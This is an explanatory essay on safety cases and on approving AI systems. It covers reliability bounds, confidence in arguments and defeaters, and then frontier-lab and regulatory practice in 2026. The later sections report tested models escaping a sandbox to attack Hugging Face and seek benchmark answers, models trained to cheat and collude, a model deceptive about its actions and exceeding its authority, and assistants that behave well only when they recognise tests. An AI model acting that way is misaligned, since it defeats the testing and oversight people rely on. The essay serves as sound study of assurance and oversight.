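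A British study group on nuclear software later discussed a companion principle to ALARP, "as confident as reasonably practicable" (ACARP). It would require operators to keep reducing both the risk and their doubt about the risk figure. Nobody had formally adopted the idea when Bishop and colleagues wrote about it.

### The worst case behind "95 per cent confident"

Suppose an expert will say only that she has confidence 1 − x that a system's failure probability is no higher than y. Bishop and colleagues work out the worst that could be true given this one statement. If she is right, the failure probability is at worst exactly y. If she is wrong, the system could fail every time. The probability of failure on the next randomly chosen demand is therefore at most

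(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

With 95 per cent confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000, x is 0.05 and y is 0.0001, so the bound is 0.050095, or about 5 per cent. Over a million conversations, the pharmacy would have to allow for an expected 50,000 or so harmful ones. Almost all of the bound comes from the 5 per cent doubt, so claiming a rate of 1 in a million at the same confidence would still leave it at about 5 per cent. To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, the expert would need 99.91 per cent confidence in the rate of 1 in 10,000.

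The bound includes the possibility that the assistant harms every customer if the committee is wrong. Few people would expect that, but nothing the expert has said rules it out, so she has to say more to lower the bound.

She could put a limit on how bad the system would be if her claim were false. Bloomfield (2024) gives the formula with such a limit, p_max, in place of the 1:

(1 − x) × y + x × p_max.

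If p_max is 1 in 100, the pharmacy's bound falls from 5 per cent to about 1 in 1,700. But the committee needs a reason to believe that p_max is that low. For wrongly changed orders, the ordering software could hold p_max at 1 in 20 by allowing at most 50,000 changes per million conversations. Nothing similar limits how often the assistant can give bad advice.

Failure-free trials reduce the bound faster, because a system that always failed would have failed the first trial. The table gives some of Bishop and colleagues' results for a claimed rate of 1 in 2,000, or 0.05 per cent.

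| Clean trials | 90% confident beforehand | 95% confident | 99% confident |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.23% | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 0.088% | 0.057% |
| 500 | 0.058% | 0.054% | 0.051% |

By the same formula, a committee that was 95 per cent confident in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or better, and then saw 520 trials without a failure, could assume a worst-case failure rate of about 1 in 7,300. The rule of three gave 1 in 174 for the same trials. The difference comes entirely from the committee's confidence before the test, so the committee has to justify that confidence with something other than the test.

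The calculation also requires trials that represent real use and a grader that never errs. The pharmacy's adversarial prompts do not represent its customers' messages, and its grader may miss failures. A more serious possibility is that the assistant, if unsafe, would also recognise tests and behave well in them. The committee would then see a clean run whether or not the assistant was safe, so the result would not reduce the 5 per cent doubt.

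In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) extended this kind of calculation to trials that may not be independent. They found that without enough confidence at the start, testing is futile and a long run of good results eventually lowers confidence in the system. In some scenarios, a run with no failures gives less confidence than a run with a few. One plausible reason is that a run with no failures may mean the trials are repeating one another, whereas mixed results show that they differ.

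The bound in the table never falls below the rate the expert first claimed, however many clean trials she sees. It can fall below that rate if she gives some probability to the system having no faults. Suppose she is 99 per cent confident that the failure rate is no worse than 1 in 2,000, and that this includes 90 per cent confidence that the system is perfect. After 500 clean trials, the bound is about 1 in 24,000. Bishop and colleagues think an expert could reasonably hold such a belief about a very simple system with some formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification). The pharmacy's block on dose changes might be simple enough to support such a belief, but its language model is not.

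### Doubt along a chain

Of the steps from the pharmacy's score to approval, the first is that the score is accurate and the fifth is that every serious hazard is controlled. Suppose the committee is 95 per cent confident in each of the first five steps. Its confidence that all five hold is lowest if no two would ever fail together, because the five doubts of 5 per cent then add up to 25 per cent. The committee can therefore be at least 75 per cent confident that all five hold, whether or not they are independent. If they are independent, it can multiply the confidences to get 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent.

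*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) points out that multiplication is also exact for a cumulative argument, where each figure is the confidence in a step given that the earlier steps hold. The pharmacy's chain is cumulative if, for example, the committee asks how likely the harm rate is to be low in use given that it is low on the test prompts.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses a safety case for cyber misuse to estimate confidence that the developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. As Bloomfield and Rushby report the example, the developer has to detect a novel attack within a day (48 per cent confidence), update the safety case within five days of that (81 per cent), and take the system offline within another day (56 per cent). Multiplying these figures gives 22 per cent confidence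 in the whole claim. They are estimates from an exercise, not measurements of a real company. Still, writing out the steps shows how much doubt an author can hide by going straight from such a claim to its evidence, the shortcut that Feakins and colleagues criticise in the cyber inability template.

Adding up the doubts in each step of an argument can make a careful author look worse than a vague one. Twenty steps, each 99 per cent certain, guarantee only 80 per cent confidence in the conclusion. An author who compresses the same argument into two steps and calls each 99 per cent certain gets 98 per cent, though the doubts are still there. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend adding doubts as the general method, because it gives low figures for the top claim and takes little account of how the argument works. In particular, it ignores the possibility that two pieces of evidence support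 the same claim.

### Evidence legs and shared assumptions

An evidence leg is a line of evidence and reasoning that supports a claim separately from others. If two legs each mislead 10 per cent of the time, independently of each other, both mislead only 1 per cent of the time.

Now suppose both legs rest on an assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and that both mislead whenever it is. When it is true, they mislead independently, 10 per cent of the time each. The chance that both mislead is

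0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0595,

or about 6 per cent. A third leg on the same assumption would reduce it to 5.1 per cent, and no number of further legs could bring it below 5.

Several benchmarks run on one model can share an assumption in this way. Suppose an unsafe assistant has a 5 per cent chance of recognising all the tests and behaving well in them. The committee could add benchmarks for refusals, drug interactions and emergencies, but an unsafe assistant would still have at least a 5 per cent chance of passing every one, so the likelihood ratio for the whole set could never fall below 0.05. A committee that starts from even odds and regards a wrong approval as 100 times worse than a needless delay needs a ratio no higher than 0.01. More benchmarks cannot lower the ratio that far, but evidence that doesn't depend on how the assistant behaves under test might.

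Legs can also share less obvious assumptions. If the pharmacy used one written guide to drug interactions to instruct both the assistant and the grader, an omission in the guide would lead the assistant to give a wrong reply and the grader to pass it. Bloomfield and Rushby model this for ordinary software, where engineers derive both the program and the test's marking scheme from one specification. In their model, which uses invented probabilities, an incorrect program passes its tests 33 per cent of the time. If the engineers first require good evidence that the specification is easy to test against, the figure falls to 13 per cent without any additional tests.

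The claim that two pieces of evidence are independent also needs support. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, engineers are 95 per cent confident in a claim from testing and 90 per cent confident from static analysis (examining the code without running it). If the two are independent, the doubts multiply to 0.5 per cent, which gives 99.5 per cent confidence. With only 90 per cent confidence in the independence, the overall figure drops to 89.5 per cent. That seems too low, because even if the two methods overlap, the engineers still have the 95 per cent confidence from testing. But the example shows that a second leg of evidence can lose its benefit when nobody has checked that it is independent of the first.

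The same arithmetic and warning apply to evidence legs, which are reasons to believe a claim, and to barriers against harm, such as a pharmacist who reviews the assistant's advice. If the assistant and the pharmacist tend to miss the same drug interactions, multiplying their error rates will make the combination look safer than it is.

### Defeaters and claim points

To see what could be wrong, a committee needs specific objections, or defeaters, because a confidence number does not identify them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of a claim, from undercutting ones, which are reasons to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. If a tester finds a real customer email that draws a dangerous reply, that rebuts the claim that the assistant never gives one. If she finds that the grader passes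 any reply containing a warning, that undercuts the clean test result, though the assistant may still be safe.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) introduced a method of the same name, built around defeaters. The person writing a safety case searches systematically for defeaters and records each one with its answer, so that a reviewer can see which objections the writer considered. The case is finished when it is "indefeasible". Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) that this does not require certainty. The writer must have considered every credible objection thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining objection would change the decision.

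They also require that the smaller claims, taken together, guarantee the larger one. A step from "we have controlled each hazard on the list" to "the system is safe" meets this standard only if the author adds a side-claim that the list is complete and covers hazards in combination. The author must also present evidence in two stages, first stating what was measured and then arguing for a useful claim that follows from it. At the pharmacy, "the grader marked none of 520 replies harmful" is the measured claim, and "customers will rarely receive harmful advice" is the useful one. Most of the difficulties with benchmarks arise in arguing from the first claim to the second.

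An author can refute a defeater, change the system to deal with it, or accept it as a residual doubt, which requires an argument that the risk is small. Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to count residual doubts, since ten minor ones may be tolerable when a hundred are not. They don't set the thresholds, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that people who apply the method have to propose their own, based on the system and the risk of deploying it.

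In an older proposal, *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011) separate the argument about risk from a confidence argument, which records why anyone should trust the risk argument's structure and basis. They thought that mixing the two produced unclear arguments with unnecessary evidence. Marks called assurance claim points connect the two arguments. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* explains that a claim point shows where the risk argument needs a confidence argument, for instance where it assumes that the engineers have identified every hazard. That paper also proposes similar marks to link the safety argument made at design time to what happens in operation.

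For the pharmacy, one claim point would sit beside the clean result and link to the evidence about the grader, where the prompts came from and how closely they resemble customers' emails. Another would sit beside the hazard list. A committee with only one afternoon for its review could read those two confidence arguments first.

### The dispute over numerical confidence

NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway doubt that anyone should calculate confidence in this way. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), they knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. Proponents usually offered an example in which the answer looked plausible, rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past cases.

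They also changed the inputs to published examples and got strange results. Under one method, reducing confidence in the completeness of a hazard list from 85 per cent to 0.01 per cent lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5 to 86.4 per cent. Under several others, a single very weak claim among 20 hardly affected overall confidence. Splitting claims could also raise overall confidence. Two claims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent, but splitting the stronger claim into ten, each still at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent.

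Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound and dealt with its defeaters. Reviewers would reject a hazard list in which they had 0.01 per cent confidence, so the calculation would not happen. If it did, the method would multiply by that figure and give a result close to zero. Bloomfield and Rushby also call the split claims contrived, because ten small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than one large one.

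This deals with the extreme examples but not with moderate doubt. Reviewers might well let an 80 per cent claim through the logical check, since Bloomfield and Rushby use that figure in their own examples. When claims cover separate hazards, they average the confidences, weighted by how much of the concern each hazard accounts for. With equal weights, nineteen claims at 99 per cent and one at 80 average 98 per cent. But if the top claim is that every hazard is under control, confidence in it cannot be higher than 80 per cent, the confidence in its weakest part. The average can reasonably describe how much of the total concern the engineers have dealt with, but an approver would be wrong to read it as the probability that the system is safe.

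The reply also doesn't supply the experiments that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the probabilities in their example model of software testing are unrealistic, and they report that few surveyed practitioners show much enthusiasm for quantitative methods. They make a more modest case for numbers, using the example of officials who understood the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion. A number might have exposed the disagreement. But managers of the Challenger space shuttle relied on numerical risk estimates that left out engineers' serious worries. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides from Rushby's institute, SRI, states that numerical doubt should not decide the outcome and recommends using it to track the weak and strong parts of an argument.

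That seems about right for the pharmacy. If one committee member is 99 per cent confident in the grader and another is 70 per cent confident, the disagreement is worth investigating even if neither figure is accurate. But if the committee multiplied its guesses and approved everything above 90 per cent, members would soon start raising their guesses to get systems approved.

### The pharmacy case rebuilt

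The engineers now withdraw their argument that the assistant should be approved because it passed, and submit a case with five parts. A pharmacist has re-marked the 520 replies. The ordering software won't let the assistant change a dose or open another customer's records. A pharmacist checks dose advice before it goes out. The first stage covers 10,000 conversations, and staff monitor them.

| Part of the case | Claim it supports | Doubt left |
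|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 520 prompts | The assistant rarely gives harmful advice in reply to prompts like these | Customers write differently, the assistant may recognise tests, and 520 trials say little about rare harms |
| Restricted permissions | The assistant cannot change a dose or read another customer's records on its own | The software may have a fault, or staff may approve changes without reading them |
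| Pharmacist's check on dose advice | Few dangerous replies about doses reach customers | The pharmacist may miss an error, or the assistant may not recognise a dose question and so never send it for checking |
| Staged release | A fault that nobody foresaw reaches few customers before staff can find it | Rare faults may not appear, and early customers may not be typical |
| Monitoring | Staff notice harm and stop the assistant in time | Some harms leave no trace in the conversation or happen too fast |

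The benchmark is still useful in this case. Suppose that at full volume 40,000 conversations a month concern doses. If the assistant's draft is dangerous in 1 of every 1,000, there are 40 dangerous drafts a month, and pharmacists who catch 95 per cent of them miss two. If the rate is 1 in 100, there are 400, and the pharmacists miss 20. A good benchmark result makes the higher rate less likely. Once the assistant is in use, the pharmacists' checks also give evidence of the rate, because pharmacists who were correcting a dozen dangerous drafts a day would soon report the problem.

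Checking 40,000 drafts a month at two minutes each would occupy about eight pharmacists full time. If the pharmacy employed only two, they would have to skim. The committee should therefore ask for the catch rate at the expected workload, which the pharmacy can measure by planting known errors in the drafts.

If the committee is 95 per cent confident in each of the five claims, it can be at least 75 per cent confident that all of them hold. That is no better than the figure for the original chain. The improvement lies in what happens if a claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two possibilities in a formula like the one for the conservative bound:

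expected harm = confidence × harm if the case is right + doubt × harm if it is wrong.

Suppose 10 conversations in a million are harmful if the safety case is right and 5,000 in a million if it is wrong. If confidence in the case is 75 per cent, a full release with a million conversations in the first month would produce about 1,260 expected harmful ones. A first stage with 10,000 conversations would produce about 13. The first stage would also probably reveal whether the case was wrong, because it would then contain about 50 harmful conversations, and staff who noticed only one in ten would still have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. So the same 75 per cent confidence might be sufficient for the first stage but nowhere near sufficient for a full release.

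This reasoning fails if the claim about monitoring is false, because a bad first stage would then look like a good one. The pharmacy can test that claim before launch by having colleagues pose as customers who have received harmful replies, to see whether staff notice.

The committee then has to decide how large the next stage should be. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how confidence in a new airliner grows. If engineers begin 95 per cent confident that it has no critical faults, a period without failures makes it likely that a period ten times as long will also be free of failures. On the first day, they need confidence only in the first few aircraft for the first few months, and experience from those supports the next step. A similar rule would let the pharmacy go from 10,000 clean conversations to 100,000 and then to a million.

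The pharmacy may use the rule only if it can justify the 95 per cent confidence it starts with. Bloomfield and Rushby, writing mainly about traditional systems, think justified confidence requires a nearly complete understanding of how a system works. The pharmacy's engineers may have that understanding of the block on dose changes, but nobody has it of a large language model. Lee and colleagues note that developers discover such a model's capabilities only after training it. The committee might therefore allow tenfold steps for actions that the ordering software controls and much smaller steps for medical advice that no pharmacist has checked.

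### When a benchmark may carry most of the weight

For some decisions, a benchmark can provide nearly all the evidence needed. Suppose the pharmacy wants a program to sort delivery complaints by courier and will tolerate 2 per cent errors. Clerks hand-label 3,000 complaints drawn at random from the past year. The program gets 30 wrong, or 1 per cent, and a cautious upper estimate of its error rate is still below 1.5 per cent. Each wrong label takes up a minute of a clerk's time. The manager could reasonably approve the program that afternoon with a one-page argument.

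That page would have to establish the following:

- The test measures the same thing that the claim is about.
- The items are a fresh random sample of the work the program will do, and nobody trained or adjusted the program on them.
- People have checked the marking, including a sample of the passes.
- The tolerable failure rate is high enough for a test of this size to establish.
- The program has no way to tell the test from ordinary work, or there is good evidence that it behaves the same in both.
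- Failures are cheap, visible and reversible.
- Any other serious hazard has its own control and its own evidence.
- The program and the work stay the same, or the pharmacy repeats the test when they change.

A wide margin makes small departures from these conditions less worrying. If the manager would tolerate an error rate of 20 per cent, a slight change in the complaints at Christmas would hardly matter.

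The pharmacy's assistant fails several of the conditions, but the committee could consider approving it for a narrower use. It could restrict the assistant to questions about delivery times, give it no access to orders and have it pass every medical question to staff. A test on sampled emails could then provide most of the evidence for the safety case. The hardest remaining task would be to show that the assistant notices medical problems mentioned in delivery complaints, such as when a customer writing about a late parcel adds that she ran out of insulin yesterday.

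## What developers and regulators ask for before approval

The pharmacy's committee can write its own rules for approving an assistant. Developers of frontier models can largely do the same, because neither the United States nor the European Union requires them to get a public body's permission before a release. These developers considerably changed their own requirements in 2026, after a test went wrong.

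### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, broke out of their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security…* reports that the models were looking for answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym. METR, which investigated independently, thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. In August, OpenAI found that it had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other.

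The models did this damage during an evaluation, before anyone had decided whether to release them. Deciding on release only after testing does not protect a developer against a model that is dangerous to test. Someone has to approve the test itself before there are any results, based on the sandbox, the monitoring and what earlier versions of the model did.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on the models it meant to deploy. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a grader rewards the results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks and that the company kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model does what its developers intend.

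### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI models as engineers are about aircraft or reactors, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Buhl and colleagues had already included training in their proposal for safety cases two years earlier.

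OpenAI recommends more than tests. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists manual checks of the training data, records that nobody can alter, and a live monitor that can pause a run automatically. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, adds worst-case stress tests, written dissents, a full account of the residual risk, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The stress tests bear on steps 2 and 3 of the seven, containment and monitoring on step 4, the account of residual risk on steps 5 and 6, and the power to pause on step 7.

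OpenAI also wants developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further progress. This is a sensible standard for the tests, but a model could meet it by still noticing tests and no longer mentioning them in its written reasoning. OpenAI's advice to hide that reasoning from automated graders reduces this danger, because training then has less opportunity to reward a model for leaving things out.

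The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. Mowshowitz thinks following all of them would be a great improvement but would still fall short of a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident, even if something stopped it.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to others, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring, because it can't yet be sure of the model's alignment. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. As a model gains wider access, OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on controls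 in the surrounding system.

"Introduced" could mean anything from a short form to a full argument with every claim numbered. Seven weeks is a short time to get from an aspiration to a full argument, so readers would need to see the completed cases before assuming that OpenAI has done it.

### How scores enter OpenAI's decision

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains in more detail what the company does with a score. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and defines severe harm as including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A pharmacy assistant that poisoned one customer would fall far below that threshold.

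Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests that stand in for a dangerous ability. It decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a new tier of risk. A model "passes" such a test by doing well at something dangerous, so a pass is a reason for concern. A low score can help rule out a tier, but a high score does not establish that the model has reached it. Experts then try to bring out the ability in other ways, and OpenAI makes what it calls a holistic judgement on all the evidence.

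Two of OpenAI's rules address problems that a score alone would not reveal. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to elicit a model's abilities as a lower bound on those abilities. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. The second rule puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety, as a safety case does.

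OpenAI first announced that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that the model had. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The conclusion did not prevent release, but it meant the model needed stronger safeguards.

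For every covered model, OpenAI also commits to documenting why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case with some defeaters listed. A reviewer would still need to check whether the justification connects each piece of evidence to a claim, because a "holistic judgement" may leave that reasoning out. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on testing before it.

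Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders make the final decision to accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules by August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November it said review by the advisory group "may" happen.

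### A release that failed its tests

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it did so because the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and worse at staying within its authority. The model would continue with a task without asking the user, or would use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

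OpenAI needed no elaborate argument to decide against shipping the new version, because it did worse than the GPT-6 Astra baseline on behaviour that matters in ordinary use. Good scores on the same tests would have been a much weaker reason to ship it.

The episode is good evidence that poor test results can stop a release at OpenAI, but it is a single case. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented it as normal business and said the model would not have been good for users, so safety and product quality were both reasons not to release it. A model that customers loved but that failed a safety test would be a harder case. OpenAI also hopes to train the same base model further. If its engineers use these tests to guide that work, they will need new tests to judge the result.

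### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's May 2025 policy required an argument about misaligned models much like a safety case. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies from that year, quotes the requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026 with version 3.0, which is built around Risk Reports. The August 2026 report makes an explicit claim about hidden capabilities that is specific enough for critics to challenge.

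Google DeepMind uses tests mainly to flag models that need further review. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan, which one or more of its internal councils must review and approve. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework also provided for a safety case review before the external launch of a model that had reached a critical capability level, and extended such reviews to some large internal deployments. As with Anthropic's early-warning tests, a dangerous model would go unreviewed if the tests failed to flag it.

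METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also found that company policies set conditions for halting development or deployment and provide for testing before, during and after deployment. However, three early policies stated only an intention to explore options for outside accountability.

### What the law requires

The table compares two sets of rules for frontier AI and one set of voluntary practices with American approval of high-risk medical devices.

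| | Disclosure | Independent check | Argument that the risk is acceptable | Permission before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Public framework, and a public report on each new model | Not required, but the developer must report how far it used outside evaluators | Summaries of risk assessments, in no set form | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Model report to the European Commission | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Yes, in writing | No |
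| US practices for AI incidents (voluntary) | Incident details, where appropriate | Recommended | Senior leaders must be satisfied with the risk | No |
| High-risk medical devices in the US | Public summary of the evidence | The regulator reviews the application | Yes | Yes |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a disclosure law. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, follow what they publish, and report serious incidents to the state. A developer with a weak argument for safety can still comply, but others can read the argument and criticise it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar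 frameworks.

The EU Code of Practice comes closer to requiring a safety case. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the EU's AI Act. Those who sign send the Commission a report on each model, explaining in detail why its risks are acceptable and under what conditions they would no longer be. OpenAI's framework uses nearly the same words because the company wrote it to satisfy both the Code and SB 53. The Code does not prescribe how to structure the argument, so a signatory could describe its tests at length and say little about why they are enough. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* notes that OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, which addresses step 7.

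Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission uses these powers after a model is on the market.

NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the US practices on 16 October. Under these practices, developers should start or resume training, evaluation or deployment only if their senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Before restarting agents after an incident, developers should check that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. Such a check would have been useful to OpenAI in September,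 when an automatic shutdown failed and a training run continued for two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and competed unfairly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office argued that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

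No court has ruled on these allegations. Bonta also claims that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. If that claim succeeds, developers will have a strong reason to check that they can support the safety claims they publish, but also a reason to make those claims vaguer.

### Approval before sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve the highest-risk medical devices before anyone can sell them. Under its regulations, reviewers consider who the device is for, the conditions in which they will use it, its reliability, and its probable benefit weighed against probable harm. Reviewers cannot accept isolated case reports or random experience as evidence of safety, which would rule out the pharmacy's live demonstration. Lower-risk devices have easier routes, and many need only be substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

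Fixed pass marks can support approval. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for eye disease caused by diabetes in photographs of the retina. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. They decided in advance that it should detect at least 85 per cent of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly clear at least 82.5 per cent of the others. It detected 87.2 per cent and cleared 90.7 per cent. These results could be strong evidence because the patients and clinics resembled those the program was meant for, and the authorisation was limited to a similar group of adults with diabetes. The trial supplied both steps 2 and 3.

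The FDA has also asked for safety cases. Between 2005 and 2009 it received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the body at a controlled rate. Many of the failures involved software, alarms or confusing screens, and a bench test of the flow rate would not have found them. In 2014 the FDA issued guidance recommending that manufacturers submit a structured argument, with evidence, that a new pump addresses the hazards of its intended use.

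A frontier developer would struggle to follow either example, because IDx-DR does one task and a pump has a list of intended uses. Nobody could run a trial on a representative sample of everything people might do with a general-purpose model. Regulators could require approval for particular high-risk uses, as the FDA does, and treat the underlying model separately. Approval for a particular use would suit the pharmacy's assistant much better than the model it runs on.

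### Do outside checks change anything?

In December 2025 Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 52 per cent. Almost none of the companies stated a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate (step 6) or described a systematic search for unknown risks (step 5). The grades depend on how the researchers weighted their criteria, and they apply to what the companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. Several of the frameworks have since changed.

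Tests by outsiders have had little visible effect. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 1,120 findings in 449 reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. It identified 179 findings of significant risk in particular models or developers. For 154 of these (86 per cent), it found no specific and proportionate public response by the company, such as a new safeguard attributed to the finding. Governments took up 40 of a wider set of 211 adverse findings in policy, but only once through binding action.

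Companies may have acted on some of the findings privately, which the study could not count, so they did not necessarily ignore 86 per cent of the warnings. But the figure does show that an outsider who reads an alarming result usually has no way to find out whether anyone dealt with it. An approver could easily fix that by requiring a written answer to every serious outside finding before release, just as a safety case includes answers to defeaters.

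Singer and colleagues are more hopeful about disclosure. They expect SB 53 to produce evidence that later policies can use, but acknowledge that California will need better evaluators and fuller incident reports. Their report is a guide to making the law work and doesn't independently test whether it does. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers now works at OpenAI. Those ties don't make the advice wrong, but they are relevant when deciding how far to trust companies.

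### The case for a fixed pass mark

Suppose a small regulator has five reviewers and receives 60 applications a year. If each safety case takes one reviewer two months, the office can review only 30 a year. It could run one standard test on all 60 in a few weeks. Applicants would know in advance what they had to achieve, and the public could compare the results. An applicant who failed could not overturn the result by submitting a better-written argument.

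A pass mark also limits the regulator's discretion, which helps if reviewers are inexperienced or under political pressure. Some frontier developers want more standardisation too. In Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI argues that international standards could provide shared definitions of good evidence and "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards". A baseline for safeguards is broader than a single score, but both are attractive because they treat everyone alike.

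Critics reply that an applicant who can't argue around a test can still train for it. Keeping the test items secret helps prevent this. In July 2026, NIST started a programme that tests models on data it withholds from developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But secrecy doesn't solve the problem that one pass mark cannot suit every use.

The regulator could set a different pass mark for each use. It would then have to explain why each test predicts behaviour in that use, why the threshold is low enough and what covers the other hazards. A fixed pass mark therefore still needs a linking argument, but the regulator writes it once instead of each applicant writing their own. The objectives for airliner software work roughly like this. This approach is efficient when products are similar and change slowly. It suits frontier models poorly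 because they change quickly. OpenAI, for example, had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only about a month after GPT-6 Astra.

The argument about small regulators is harder to answer. A safety case protects nobody if the reviewer cannot tell a good one from a bad one, and a crude test that stops the worst systems may then do more good. A regulator with few staff could use the test on most applications and save its reviewers for those where a failure would be serious.

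### When the applicant writes the argument

A developer who wants approval has reasons to write a favourable safety case, besides the confirmation bias that worries Leveson. The people who write it may not believe its conclusion. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes him as saying that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Readers of the reports would not have learned this from him while he worked there. The dissents in OpenAI's September guidelines could bring such doubts to the approver's attention if employees can write them without risking their jobs.

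Developers usually defend writing their own safety cases by saying that nobody else knows the system well enough. Benchmark results are no more independent, because the developer normally chooses and runs the tests. British nuclear operators also write their own safety cases, but their regulator protects the public because it has expertise, access and the power to refuse permission if it isn't convinced. Reviewers of frontier AI have some expertise, a little access and almost no power to refuse permission before release.

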